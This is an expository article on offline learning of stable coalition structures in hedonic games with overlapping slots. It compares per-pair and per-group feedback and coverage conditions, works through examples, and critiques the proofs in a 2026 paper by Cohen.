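# Learning players' preferences from logged games: per-pair versus per-group utility feedback

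## Logged games, stable outcomes and the two kinds of feedback

Coalition formation, a branch of game theory, studies how self-interested agents sort themselves into groups. Most work on it assumes that whoever proposes the groups already knows what every agent wants. Offline learning drops that assumption. The learner receives a fixed file of past groupings, with some record of how much each agent benefited, and cannot run trials of its own. From this file, it must propose an arrangement that no agent wants to leave. How well it can do depends on which groupings the file contains and how finely the file breaks down the benefits.

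*Offline Learning of Nash Stable Coalition Structures with Possibly Overlapping Coalitions* (Cohen, 2026) uses a large consulting firm as its running example. Managers must staff client projects in several domains, such as finance and logistics, and a consultant may work in more than one. Two people who do well together in logistics may clash in finance. The managers do not fully know who works well with whom, and they cannot experiment to find out, because trial teams cost money, disrupt the organisation and put client relationships at risk. They do have records of past project outcomes and colleagues' reviews of one another after those projects. They want to use these records to form teams that no consultant would rather switch out of. The paper appeared in the proceedings of AAMAS 2026, a conference on multi-agent systems.

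### Slots, actions and pair values

The model extends hedonic games, which Drèze and Greenberg introduced in economics in 1980. In a hedonic game, every agent ends up in exactly one group and cares only about who else is in it. With n agents, each agent could belong to 2ⁿ⁻¹ different groups, and describing its preferences in full would take a number for each one. Additively separable games don't need a number for every group. *Deviation Dynamics in Cardinal Hedonic Games* (Zech and Bullinger, 2025) defines them as games in which each agent assigns a value to every other agent, and its utility from a group is the sum of the values it assigns to the other members. The game is symmetric if any two agents assign the same value to each other.

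Cohen adds k numbered slots, which can be thought of as rooms. Each agent's action is the non-empty set of slots it joins. The agents in a slot form a coalition, and coalitions can overlap if agents may join more than one slot. Cohen also lets the value of a pair depend on the slot, so two consultants can have a high value for each other in logistics and a negative value in finance. The ordinary symmetric hedonic game is the special case in which there are as many slots as agents, each agent joins exactly one slot, and each pair has the same value in every slot.

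Write $d_{ij}^{\ell}$ for the pair value of agents i and j in slot ℓ. If **a** is the joint action, the list of everyone's actions, then agent i's mean utility is the sum of its pair values over the slots it joins and the partners it meets there:

$$d_i(\mathbf{a})=\sum_{\ell\in a_i}\ \sum_{j\neq i,\ \ell\in a_j} d_{ij}^{\ell}$$

Cohen models each noisy interaction as a random draw between −1 and 1 whose mean is the pair value. Neither the learner nor the agents need to know that mean.

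Additivity keeps the number of unknowns small. With ten agents and five slots, each agent has 31 possible actions, which makes about 820 trillion joint actions. The utilities of all these joint actions depend on only 225 pair values.

An agent plays a pure strategy if it picks one action with certainty. Under a mixed strategy, it draws its action from a probability distribution, independently of the other agents, and its utility $V_i$ is then an expected value.

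### Measuring how far an outcome is from stable

An outcome is Nash stable if no agent gains from a unilateral deviation, that is, from changing its own strategy while all the others keep theirs. The gap measures how far a joint strategy φ falls short of this:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\varphi)=\max_i\Big[\max_{\varphi_i'}V_i(\varphi_i',\varphi_{-i})-V_i(\varphi)\Big]$$

Here $\varphi_{-i}$ stands for the strategies of everyone except i. The inner maximum is the best i could do against them, and the bracket is what i would gain by switching to the strategy that achieves it. The outer maximum picks the agent with the most to gain. A gap of zero means φ is Nash stable, and φ is ε-stable if the gap is at most ε.

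Take three consultants and two slots, with these pair values:

| Pair | Slot 1 (finance) | Slot 2 (logistics) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| Ana and Cleo | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Ben and Cleo | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Suppose Ana joins finance, Ben joins logistics and Cleo joins both. Ana and Ben each meet only Cleo. Ana gets 0.4, Ben gets 0.1 and Cleo gets 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Ben has no better option, since finance would give him −0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3, and Cleo would lose by dropping either slot. But Ana could add logistics, where Ben and Cleo are together worth 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 to her. This would raise her total from 0.4 to 0.9, so the gap is 0.5.

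After Ana makes that move, Cleo is with her in logistics as well, and Cleo's utility falls to 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.2. Cleo would get 0.4 by keeping only finance, so the gap is now 0.2. Once Cleo leaves logistics, Ana has 1.2, Ben 0.8 and Cleo 0.4. The outcome is Nash stable, because nobody can do better by changing only their own memberships, and Ana belongs to two coalitions at once.

### Why a stable outcome exists, and why finding one can be hard

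Half the sum of the three utilities was 0.5 at the start of this example. It rose to 1.0 when Ana moved and to 1.2 when Cleo moved. These increases, 0.5 and 0.2, equal Ana's and Cleo's own gains in utility.

The same holds in every symmetric game with fixed pair values. When an agent leaves a slot, it loses its pair value with each member who stays, and by symmetry each of those members loses the same amount. When it joins a slot, pair values are gained in the same way. Nothing changes in the other slots. The sum of all utilities therefore changes by twice the mover's own gain. Half the sum changes by exactly that gain, which makes it what game theorists call a potential. Every improving move raises the potential, and there are only finitely many joint actions, so a sequence of improving moves must end at one where no agent can gain by moving. At least one pure stable outcome therefore always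 exists. Bogomolnaia and Jackson made this observation for ordinary symmetric hedonic games, as *Hedonic Games with Graph-restricted Communication* (2016) recounts, and Cohen proves it for overlapping coalitions.

Both conditions matter. If a pair's value depended on how many other people were in the room, a person moving in would also change what the existing members got from one another, and the mover's gain would no longer be half of the total change.

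The potential argument does not guarantee that the moves end soon. Gairing and Savani (2015), in *Computing stable outcomes in symmetric additively-separable hedonic games*, show that finding a Nash stable partition is PLS-complete even when every value is known. PLS (polynomial local search) is the class of problems that ask for a solution no small change can improve, where one can quickly check whether a small change improves a given solution. A PLS-complete problem is at least as hard as any other problem in the class, and computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm solves it.

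Gairing and Savani's proof starts from the party affiliation game, in which each player joins one of two parties and wants to be with friends and away from enemies. Schäffer and Yannakakis had proved that finding a stable outcome of that game is PLS-complete. The proof adds two extra players. Every original player values both equally, at more than all the original values combined, and the two extra players dislike each other even more strongly. In any stable partition, the extra players are in different groups and every original player joins one of them, which gives exactly two groups. The stable partitions match the stable outcomes of the party game one to one. In Cohen's model, the party game is the game with two slots, one slot per agent and equal values in both, so it doesn't need the extra players.

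The problem is easy if no pair value is negative, because everyone can sit together. If all pair values are negative, an ordinary hedonic game has a trivial solution with everyone alone, but a firm with only two rooms cannot separate ten consultants. With two slots, each agent assigned to one slot, and only negative values, the problem is again PLS-complete.

The hardness concerns exact stability in pure strategies. A small gap is much easier to reach when the values are known. *Learning in Congestion Games with Bandit Feedback* (Cui, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) analyses a simple procedure for any known potential game. In each round, the player with the most to gain switches to its best reply. As long as some player can gain more than ε, each round raises the potential by more than ε. In the slot model, the potential ranges over an interval of width at most kn(n−1), so at most kn(n−1)/ε such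 rounds can occur. For ten agents, five slots and ε = 0.1, the bound is 4,500 rounds, which takes very little computing.

Without symmetry, a Nash stable partition may not exist. Suppose Ana values Ben at 1 and Ben values Ana at −1. If they share a group, Ben leaves, and if they are apart, Ana follows him, so no partition is stable. (This example does have a stable outcome if groups can overlap, there are two slots and Ana may join both, because Ben then can't avoid her by switching slots.) *Computational complexity in additive hedonic games* (Sung and Dimitrov, 2008) proves that deciding whether a Nash stable partition exists is NP-complete in the strong sense, so no efficient test is known even for games where all the values are small numbers.

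If Ana and Ben each toss a coin between two slots, neither can do better by changing strategy alone. More generally, by Nash's theorem, every finite game has a stable mixed strategy, even if it has no stable pure one. Cohen can therefore extend the results on mixed strategies to asymmetric values, though this requires estimating two values per pair instead of one. Cohen does not extend the results on pure strategies.

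### Learning the values and finding a stable outcome

Learning utilities and finding a stable outcome are separate tasks, and a learner can manage one without the other. Sliwinski and Zick, in *Learning Hedonic Games*, show this for a different kind of stability, core stability, under which no group of agents could leave together and all be better off. In an additively separable game, a learner can use sampled groups and their utilities to predict the utilities of similar groups, but it cannot always find an outcome that none of the sampled groups would leave. A partition that is stable for the estimated values may contain groups that were not in the samples, and the estimates for those groups can be badly wrong. Sliwinski and Zick also identify classes of games in which a learner can find a stable outcome from samples but cannot efficiently learn the utilities.

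For Nash stability, too, a learner often needs less than the full set of values. In the final outcome of the three-consultant example, Ben stays out of finance because Ana and Cleo are together worth −0.3 to him there. He would stay out whether their separate values were −0.5 and 0.2 or −0.1 and −0.2.

The learner needs no data when each agent joins exactly one slot and pair values do not vary by slot. If every agent chooses uniformly at random among the k slots, an agent meets each of the others with probability 1/k whichever slot it picks. All slots then give it the same expected utility, so it has no reason to deviate, and the gap is zero whatever the preferences are.

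Cohen states this result in a remark, but requires only that each agent be free to choose any single slot, which is too weak a condition. For example, if two agents are worth 1 to each other in slot 1 and 0 in slot 2, and each picks a slot by coin toss, they meet in slot 1 a quarter of the time and each expects 0.25. An agent who always chooses slot 1 meets the other there half the time and expects 0.5, so the gap is 0.25. The result also fails if agents may join both slots at once and the pair is worth 1 in each. Each agent then expects 0.5 when both toss a coin, but an agent who joins both slots gets 1.

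When both conditions hold, a learner with an empty log can output a perfectly stable mixed strategy. Any proof that learning is impossible must therefore use a game that violates at least one condition, or require a pure outcome. Cohen sets uniform mixing aside because it ignores what the agents want. That objection is fair, but the gap does not measure how well the agents' preferences are met. Suppose two agents each get 1 whenever they choose the same one of ten rooms. They each get 0.1 on average if they mix uniformly and 1 if they agree on a room, but the gap is zero in both cases.

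### What the log records

The log consists of M records, each with a joint action and some information about the resulting utilities. Cohen assumes that the joint actions were drawn independently from a fixed probability distribution, the logging policy (which Cohen calls the "exploration policy"). A real firm's records would hardly be independent, since managers who have seen two people clash in March are unlikely to pair them again in April. Cohen defends independence as a standard assumption in offline learning and suggests keeping only a subsample of the records to weaken the dependence between them. If the logging policy gives a joint action probability zero, that action never appears, however long the log. Most of the theory consists of coverage conditions, which specify what must appear.

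A record gives the agents' utilities at one of two levels of detail. Semi-bandit, or per-pair, feedback lists each agent's utility from every partner in every slot it joined, as the consultants' reviews of one another do. Bandit, or per-group, feedback gives only one total for each agent, summed over all its partners and slots, as if each consultant had filled in a single satisfaction score at the end of the year. The names come from bandit problems, in which a gambler sees only the payoff of the machine just played.

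The term "agent-level" has opposite meanings in Cohen's work and in work on congestion games, where players share facilities such as roads and the payoff from each facility depends on how many use it. Cohen calls per-pair feedback "agent-level" and per-group feedback "coalition-level". *Offline congestion games* (Jiang, Cui and colleagues, 2022) uses "agent-level" for a log with only each player's total reward, and "facility-level" for the finer kind, with a separate reward for each facility. A navigation company that stores the delay on every road has facility-level data. A company that advertises several products on many websites and knows only the sales of each product has agent-level data in this second sense, which is bandit feedback. The paper also studies a third, coarser kind, "game-level" feedback, in which the log holds only the sum of all players' rewards.

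The difference between the two main kinds already shows in one record of the three-consultant example. Take the joint action after Ana's move, with Ana and Cleo in both slots and Ben in logistics, and leave out the noise:

| Feedback | Utilities in the record |
|---|---|
| Per-pair | Finance: Ana and Cleo 0.4. Logistics: Ana and Ben 0.8, Ana and Cleo −0.3, Ben and Cleo 0.1 |
| Per-group | Ana 0.9, Ben 0.9, Cleo 0.2 |

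A learner with the per-pair record can see that Cleo should leave logistics, where her two partners are together worth −0.2 to her. A learner with only the three totals can use symmetry to recover 0.8 for Ana and Ben in logistics and 0.1 for Ben and Cleo. Ana and Cleo share both slots, so the totals give only the sum of their two pair values, 0.1. If those values are 0.4 in finance and −0.3 in logistics, Cleo wants to leave logistics, but if they are 0.05 in each, she wants to stay. A record in which Ana and Cleo share just one slot would let the learner tell which is true, but the logging policy may never produce one.

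## Proofs of impossibility: different games that produce the same log

A learner can fail because its log is too short or because the log lacks the right kind of record, and more data fixes only the first problem. To prove that the right kind of record is missing, theorists build two games that agree on every joint action the logging policy can produce but differ on others. Both games then generate each possible log with the same probability, so the learner's output cannot depend on which game it faces. If no strategy has a small gap in both games, the learner fails in at least one of them, however many records it has.

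Suppose that for every joint strategy, the gaps in the two games add up to at least c. Then every joint strategy has a gap of at least c/2 in at least one of the games. Both games produce the same log, so a learner that picks its output at random produces each joint strategy with the same probability in both. In at least one game, its output therefore has a gap of at least c/2 at least half the time.

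A proof of this kind shows that loosening a coverage condition in a specific way expands the class of games to include two that no learner can tell apart. A particular game that fails the condition may still be easy, like those that uniform mixing solves without any data.

### A log of the equilibrium alone

In offline reinforcement learning, where one agent learns from past records how to act over many steps, a log is enough if it covers what the best policy does. The learner scores every option pessimistically, so poorly documented options get low scores and it chooses the well-documented best one. Cui and Du (2022) proved in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* that a log covering an equilibrium is not enough for games, even when there are only two players with opposed interests and two actions each.

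In their example, one player picks a row and wants a high number, while the other picks a column and wants a low one. The two games differ in one cell:

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| a₂ | 0 in game 1, 1 in game 2 | 0.75 |

The logging policy never picks (a₂, b₁) and picks each of the other three cells a third of the time. The only equilibrium of game 1 is (a₁, b₁). Switching would lower the row player's payoff from 0.25 to 0, and a switch by the column player would raise it to 0.5. The only equilibrium of game 2 is (a₂, b₂), where switching would lower the row player's payoff from 0.75 to 0.5 and a switch by the column player would raise it to 1. Both equilibrium cells appear many times in the log, but whether each is an equilibrium depends on the payoff in the missing cell, so the learner can't tell which to recommend.

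Cui and Du measure the gap as the sum of what the two players could gain, and state, without showing the calculation, that it is at least 0.25 in one of the games. To check this, suppose the learner's output plays a₁ with probability p and b₁ with probability q. In game 1, the row player can get 0.5 − 0.25q by always playing a₁, and the column player can hold the row player's payoff to 0.25p by always playing b₁, so the gap is at least the difference, 0.5 − 0.25(p + q). In game 2, the row player can get 0.75 + 0.25q by always playing a₂, and the column player can hold the payoff to 0.75 − 0.25p by always playing b₂, so the gap is at least 0.25(p + q). The two bounds add up to 0.5, so one of the gaps is at least 0.25. If the gap counts only the player with the most to gain, as Cohen's does, one of the gaps is still at least 0.125.

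According to Cui and Du, the log needs unilateral coverage, which means that for some equilibrium, it covers every joint action that can arise when one player departs from that equilibrium in any way and the other sticks to it. They prove that this is enough in two-player zero-sum games. In each game in their example, the log misses just one such departure, so no weaker version of the condition is enough. The same example works when the players move in turn, and they extend it to larger sets of actions. They also point out that other minimal conditions might exist, since some conditions are neither weaker nor stronger than others.

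*Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* (2026) extends unilateral coverage to games in which players hold private information. The paper finds that hiding information can change what the log must contain by changing how the players behave in equilibrium.

In the slot model with ten agents and five slots, each agent has 30 alternatives to its current action, so unilateral coverage requires the log to contain a stable outcome and all 300 joint actions that are one agent's move away from it. Each extra slot roughly doubles that number. Unlike a general game, however, the slot model has structure that would let a learner predict one joint action from others, because the same pair values appear in many joint actions.

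### Size coverage

Cohen uses this structure in a condition that considers only how many members a team has. If a consultant's move could produce a finance team of four, the log should contain some finance team of four, whoever its members were.

To state this exactly, write $d_\ell^{\varphi}(\alpha)$ for the probability that slot ℓ has α members when the agents play φ, and $d_\ell^{\rho}(\alpha)$ for the same probability under the logging policy ρ. Size coverage holds if there is a stable strategy φ* such that, for every agent i, every strategy $\varphi_i'$ it could switch to, every slot ℓ and every size α,

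$$d_\ell^{(\varphi^*_{-i},\,\varphi_i')}(\alpha)>0\quad\text{implies}\quad d_\ell^{\rho}(\alpha)>0.$$

When one agent moves, the size of each slot changes by at most one, so at most three sizes per slot matter around a pure stable outcome. With ten agents and five slots, that is at most 15 combinations of slot and size, instead of 301 joint actions. A logging policy that picks joint actions uniformly at random always satisfies the condition, because it can produce every possible size.

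Cohen claims that with per-pair feedback, size coverage is both necessary and sufficient for learning an approximately stable outcome. In Theorem 2, Cohen argues that it is necessary because, if the log may miss even one of the required sizes, then for any learner there is a game in which the output has a gap of at least 1/2.

### Cohen's six-agent games

The proof uses two games, each with six agents, two slots and no noise in the utilities. Each agent joins exactly one slot. In slot 1, any two members are worth 1 to each other, except at one group size, where they are worth −1. That size is three in the first game and six in the second. In slot 2, in both games, an agent gets 0 if it is alone and −1/2 in total if it has company.

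The logging policy picks uniformly among the 36 joint actions that put two, four or five agents in slot 1. The games agree on all of these, so their logs are identical even though they show every pair's utility. The gap of a single partition depends only on how many agents are in slot 1:

| Agents in slot 1 | In the log? | Utility of each, first game | Utility of each, second game | Gap, first game | Gap, second game |
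|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | – | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | no | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | no | −2 | 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | yes | 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | yes | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | no | 5 | −5 | 0 | 5 |

With two agents in slot 1, for instance, the other four each get −1/2. If one of those four joined slot 1, it would get −2 in the first game, where three is the bad number, and 2 in the second. So the outcome is stable in the first game and has a gap of 2.5 in the second. Every row of the table has a gap of at least 0.5 in at least one game. The learner's safest partition puts everyone in slot 2, with a gap of exactly 0.5 in both games.

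The theorem also requires that the log miss at most one of the sizes needed for size coverage. Cohen checks this for the first game at the outcome with two agents in slot 1 and says that only size 3 is missing, but size 1, which arises when one of the two leaves, is missing too. This slip is easy to fix, because the first game has another stable outcome, with all six agents in slot 1. A move away from it leaves five there, a size the log contains. In the second game, the stable outcome has five agents in slot 1, and a move away from it results in four or six there. So in both games the log misses only the case in which slot 1 is full and slot 2 is empty.

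The step from single partitions to mixed strategies has a more serious error. Let q be the probability that the learner's output puts exactly five agents in slot 1. Cohen argues that the gap is at least q in the first game and at least 1 − q in the second, which would make one of them at least 1/2. The derivation splits each agent's expected gain from a deviation into two parts, one for the cases with five agents in slot 1 and one for all other cases. It then replaces the maximum of the sum by the sum of the two maxima. These are not equal in general:

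$$\max_i\,(x_i+y_i)\ \le\ \max_i x_i+\max_i y_i$$

The agent with the most to gain may differ between the two sets of cases, and a deviation that raises an agent's utility in one set may lower it by as much in the other. A lower bound on the right-hand side is therefore not necessarily a lower bound on the gap.

Both intermediate claims are false. If everyone is in slot 2, then q = 0, but the gap in the second game is 0.5, not 1. If each agent independently chooses slot 1 with probability 0.99, then q is about 0.057 and the gap in the first game is only about 0.050.

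The bound of 1/2 is still correct, by the following argument, which is not in Cohen's paper. Suppose some mixed strategy had a gap below 1/2 in both games. Take the agent least likely to choose slot 1, and let p be the probability that it does. Let S be the expected number of the other five agents in slot 1, and let Π be the probability that all five are there.

In the second game, slot 1 is worth S − 10Π to this agent and slot 2 is worth −(1 − Π)/2. The difference is S + 0.5 − 10.5Π, and the agent would gain (1 − p) times this difference by always choosing slot 1. Since p is at most S/5 and Π is at most (S/5)⁵, the gain can stay below 1/2 only if S/5 is above 0.73, so the learner must put the others in slot 1 most of the time.

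In the first game, the difference between the slots is S + 0.5 − 0.5Π − 4P₂, where P₂ is the probability that exactly two of the other five are in slot 1. With S above 3.65, P₂ is at most 0.45 and the difference is at least 1.85, so p must be above 0.72 to keep the gain from always choosing slot 1 below 1/2. Since p is the smallest of the six probabilities, every agent chooses slot 1 at least that often. This lowers P₂ and raises the difference, and repeating the calculation twice gives p above 0.85 and then above 0.88. Slot 1 is then so crowded that, in the second game, the agent would gain at least 0.56 by always choosing slot 2. Therefore, no mixed strategy has a gap below 1/2 in both games.

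### What changes when pair values are fixed

Even with its proof repaired, Theorem 2 does not apply to the slot model, because its games let a pair's value change with the size of the coalition. In the first game, two agents are worth 1 to each other when they are alone in slot 1 and −1 when a third joins them. The slot model gives each pair one fixed mean value per slot, and Cohen's method for per-pair feedback relies on this when it averages a pair's utilities over all the records in which the two met.

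If the pair values were fixed, the six-agent log would determine all 30 of them, because each pair appears together in slot 1 in some records and in slot 2 in others. The learner could then compute a stable outcome, and the missing size wouldn't matter. In Cohen's two games, however, an agent's utility depends only on how many others are in its slot. Congestion games work the same way, and a condition about sizes makes sense for them.

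Size coverage is the wrong condition for fixed pair values, because a log can satisfy it without containing any information about the one pair value that matters. Consider an example, again not from Cohen's paper, with four agents and two slots. Agent 2 can only use slot 1, while agents 1, 3 and 4 can each choose either slot. Two games differ only in what agents 1 and 2 are worth to each other in slot 1, which is +1 in one game and −1 in the other. All other pair values are 0 in both games.

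The logging policy always puts agent 1 in slot 2 and assigns agents 3 and 4 at random. Agents 1 and 2 never meet, so the two games produce identical per-pair logs containing only zeros.

Size coverage nevertheless holds in both games. Depending on where agents 3 and 4 go, each slot has one, two or three members in the log. The game with value +1 has a stable outcome with agents 1 and 2 in slot 1 and agents 3 and 4 in slot 2. The game with value −1 has a stable outcome with agents 2 and 3 in slot 1 and agents 1 and 4 in slot 2. Both outcomes have two agents in each slot, so a single move leads only to sizes one, two and three, which all appear in the log.

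Suppose the learner's output puts agent 1 in slot 1 with probability p. In the game with value +1, agent 1 gets p and could get 1 by always choosing slot 1, so the gap is 1 − p. In the game with value −1, agent 1 gets −p and could get 0 by always choosing slot 2, so the gap is p. The two gaps sum to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

The example depends on agent 2 having no choice. If agent 2 could also use slot 2, the learner could put both agents there. Neither would gain by moving alone to slot 1, whatever value they place on being together there, so the outcome would be stable in both games. Cohen's model permits this restriction because it allows agents to have different sets of actions, and the restriction is realistic for specialists.

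This contradicts the other half of Cohen's claim, that size coverage is sufficient with per-pair feedback (Theorem 3). It also makes Theorem 2, as worded, true for fixed pair values, but for a reason that conflicts with Theorem 3, since a learner that can fail even when no size is missing can also fail when one may be missing.

### Pair coverage

The repair is to ask who has met whom. Write $d_\ell^{\varphi}(j,h)$ for the probability that agents j and h are both in slot ℓ under φ, and $d_\ell^{\rho}(j,h)$ for the same probability under the logging policy. Pair coverage holds if there is a stable strategy φ* such that, for every agent i, every strategy $\varphi_i'$ it could switch to, every slot ℓ and every two agents j and h,

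$$d_\ell^{(\varphi^*_{-i},\,\varphi_i')}(j,h)>0\quad\text{implies}\quad d_\ell^{\rho}(j,h)>0.$$

The condition counts keeping the same strategy as a switch, so it also covers the pairs that share a slot in the stable outcome. When the condition holds, a learner with per-pair feedback and a long enough log can estimate what each agent gets in φ* and what it would get by switching to any other strategy, which are the values needed to check that φ* is stable. The four-agent log fails the condition in both games, because agents 1 and 2 share slot 1 either in the stable outcome or after agent 1 moves, and the log never has them there together.

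Pair coverage requires the log to contain only the pairs of players who share a team at the stable outcome or could share one after a single move. Suppose ten consultants may join finance and three of them are in it at the stable outcome. The log must contain the 3 pairs within the team and the 21 pairs of a member and an outsider, since any outsider could join. It can leave out the other 21 pairs, which consist of two outsiders, because no single move would bring both into the team.

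The condition can also hold when the log contains very few joint actions. For example, if agents may join every slot at once, a log in which every agent always joins every slot satisfies it. With per-pair feedback, repeating this one joint action often enough to average out the noise gives all 225 pair values for ten agents and five slots. Yet the log contains only one group size per slot, so it usually fails size coverage. For fixed pair values, then, size coverage is not necessary for a complete log, and it does not guarantee even a useful one.

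Unilateral coverage implies pair coverage, because a log that contains every joint action one move away from a stable outcome also contains every pair that meets in those joint actions. Pair coverage is the weaker condition, and the additive structure makes it sufficient.

Pair coverage can't be loosened by even one pair. We can show this by removing agents 3 and 4 from the example, since they were there only to vary the sizes. Agent 2 is then in slot 1, agent 1 is always in slot 2 in the log, and the only missing record is of the two together in slot 1. The gaps are still 1 − p and p.

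### When the log holds only totals

By Cohen's Theorem 4, size coverage is too weak with per-group feedback, because for any learner there is a game that satisfies it but in which the learner's output has a gap of at least 1/20. The four-agent example already proves a stronger version. Its two games produce identical per-pair logs, and therefore identical totals, and the learner's output has a gap of at least 1/2 in one of them. But that example is just as hard with per-pair feedback, so it doesn't show what is lost by seeing only totals. Showing that requires two games with the same totals but different per-pair records.

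Cohen's construction aims at exactly this. It has three agents and three slots, and each agent may choose slot 1, slot 2, slot 3, or slots 1 and 2 together. The pair values again depend on the size of the coalition:

| | Slot 1, two members | Slot 1, three members | Slot 2, two members | Slot 2, three members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | −1 |
| Second game | 1 | −1/4 | 1 | −1/4 |

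In both games, a pair in slot 3 is worth −1/2 when two agents are there and −1/4 when all three are. The logging policy picks uniformly among ten joint actions. In one, all three agents join slots 1 and 2. In three, two agents join slots 1 and 2 and the third is alone in slot 3. In the other six, two agents are in slot 3 and the third is alone in slot 1 or slot 2.

The games differ only when slot 1 or slot 2 has three members, and the log contains this only when all three agents join both slots. In the first game, each agent then gets 1/2 − 1 for each of its two partners, a total of −1. In the second game, it gets −1/4 four times, which is also −1. Per-pair records would distinguish the two games, but these totals do not.

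The two logs match, but the games share a stable outcome, with two agents in slot 2 and the third alone in slot 3. The two in slot 2 get 1 each. Either of them would get 0 in slot 1, −1/2 in slot 3 and still 1 in slots 1 and 2 together. The third agent gets 0. It would also get 0 in slot 1, and joining slot 2, with or without slot 1, would give it −2 in the first game and −1/2 in the second. No agent gains by moving, so the gap is zero in both games. Cohen's lists of stable outcomes for the two games, in Lemmas 10 and 11, both include this outcome. A learner that always recommends it succeeds in both games without reading the log, so this pair of games cannot prove a bound of 1/20 or any other positive bound.

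The proof makes another error in its last lines, where it multiplies the gap by 1/10 because a certain joint action has probability 1/10 in the log. But an output's gap depends on the game and the output, not on how often the logging policy chose a given joint action.

Cohen's May 2026 version in the AAMAS proceedings repeats the size condition and both theorems unchanged and leaves the full proofs to a separate appendix. There seems to be no published correction.

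### Two agents whose totals cancel

A smaller pair of games, which is not in Cohen's paper either, does what Theorem 4 set out to do and keeps the pair values fixed. There are two agents with the same four actions as before: slot 1, slot 2, slot 3, or slots 1 and 2 together. Their values for each other are:

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game A | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Game B | −1 | 1 | −1 |

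In game A, it is stable for both agents to choose slot 1, and in game B, for both to choose slot 2. The log contains three kinds of joint action. When both agents choose both slot 1 and slot 2, each agent's total is 1 − 1 = 0 in game A and −1 + 1 = 0 in game B. When both choose slot 3, each total is −1 in both games, and when they choose two different single slots, it is 0 in both. The logs are therefore identical. With per-pair feedback, a single record of the first kind would show which slot has the positive value, and therefore which game produced the log.

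The log satisfies pair coverage because the two agents appear together in each of the three slots. It satisfies size coverage because each slot has zero members in some record, one in another and two in another. Slot 3 is included because size coverage also requires records of empty slots. When one agent is in slot 1 and the other is in slot 3, slot 2 is empty without the agents being together in slot 1.

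To bound the gaps, let $s_i$ be the probability that agent i is in slot 1, $t_i$ the probability that it is in slot 2, and $z_i$ the probability that it chooses slot 3. If an agent joins slots 1 and 2 together, this counts towards both $s_i$ and $t_i$. The two agents always get the same utility as each other, which is

$$V_A=s_1s_2-t_1t_2-z_1z_2,\qquad V_B=-s_1s_2+t_1t_2-z_1z_2.$$

The first two terms cancel when we add these, so $V_A+V_B=-2z_1z_2$.

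Agent 1's best reply in game A is to choose slot 1 alone, which gives it $s_2$. In game B, its best reply is slot 2 alone, which gives it $t_2$. Its possible gains in the two games therefore add up to $s_2+t_2+2z_1z_2$. Whenever agent 2 is not in slot 3, it is in slot 1, slot 2 or both, so $s_2+t_2$ is at least $1-z_2$. This gives

$$\mathrm{Gap}_A+\mathrm{Gap}_B\ \ge\ 1-z_2+2z_1z_2.$$

The same argument for agent 2 gives the bound with $z_1$ and $z_2$ exchanged. Let z be the smaller of the two probabilities. Since $z_1z_2$ is at least z², the bound that subtracts z implies that the sum of the gaps is at least 1 − z + 2z². This expression has a minimum of 7/8 at z = 1/4, so the gap is at least 7/16 in at least one of the games.

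The lower bound of 7/16 is the best possible for these two games. If each agent chooses slot 3 with probability 1/4 and slots 1 and 2 with probability 3/8 each, then in both games each agent has an expected utility of −1/16 and could get 3/8 by deviating, so the gap is exactly 7/16. A learner that must output a pure outcome does worse. Its gap is at least 1 in one of the games, because the gains from deviating are whole numbers and the two gaps add up to at least 1.

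As with Ana and Cleo, the learner could tell the games apart from a record in which the two agents share only one of slots 1 and 2. With totals, then, the log must contain more than a meeting of each pair in each slot that matters. It must also include combinations of meetings from which the learner can work out the separate values, or at least the sums on which the agents' decisions depend.

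## From error bars to a stable outcome: the general method

Even a log with the right records gives only noisy averages, and one average may be based on thousands of records while another is based on three. The learner has to use these estimates, and bounds on their errors, to find an outcome that is stable under the true utilities. *Provably Efficient Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Strategy-wise Bonus* (Cui and Du, 2022) introduced a method for this in games with any number of players. Cohen uses a version of it for both kinds of feedback, changing only the estimates and their error bars.

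### The surrogate gap

The learner estimates each agent's mean utility from every joint action **a**. It then attaches a bonus $b_i(\mathbf{a})$ to each estimate $\hat v_i(\mathbf{a})$. The bonus is an error bar wide enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$|d_i(\mathbf{a})-\hat v_i(\mathbf{a})|\le b_i(\mathbf{a})\quad\text{for all agents and joint actions at once.}$$

The word "bonus" comes from online learning, where the same quantity rewards a learner for trying actions it knows little about. An offline learner can't try actions, so here the bonus only measures how little the learner knows.

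Adding the bonus to the estimate gives an optimistic value, and subtracting it gives a pessimistic one. For a mixed joint strategy φ, the learner averages these over the joint actions that φ can produce. Write $\overline V_i(\varphi)$ for the optimistic average and $\underline V_i(\varphi)$ for the pessimistic one. The surrogate gap is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Gap}}(\varphi)=\max_i\Big[\max_{\varphi_i'}\overline V_i(\varphi_i',\varphi_{-i})-\underline V_i(\varphi)\Big].$$

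It has the same form as the true gap, but it overstates what each agent could get by deviating and understates what the agent gets now. If the error bars hold, then for every agent and every deviation

$$V_i(\varphi_i',\varphi_{-i})-V_i(\varphi)\ \le\ \overline V_i(\varphi_i',\varphi_{-i})-\underline V_i(\varphi).$$

Taking the maximum over deviations and agents on both sides gives $\mathrm{Gap}(\varphi)\le\widehat{\mathrm{Gap}}(\varphi)$. The learner can compute the surrogate gap $\widehat{\mathrm{Gap}}(\varphi)$ from the log, so it can bound how unstable any proposed strategy is. It outputs the strategy with the smallest surrogate gap it can find.

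In the stable outcome of the three-consultant example, Ana is in both slots, Ben is in logistics and Cleo is in finance. Suppose the estimates equal the true pair values, and every pair value has an error bar of 0.05. An agent's bonus is the sum of the error bars for the partners it meets.

| | Pessimistic value now | Best optimistic value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
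| Ben | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.1 |
| Cleo | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.1 |

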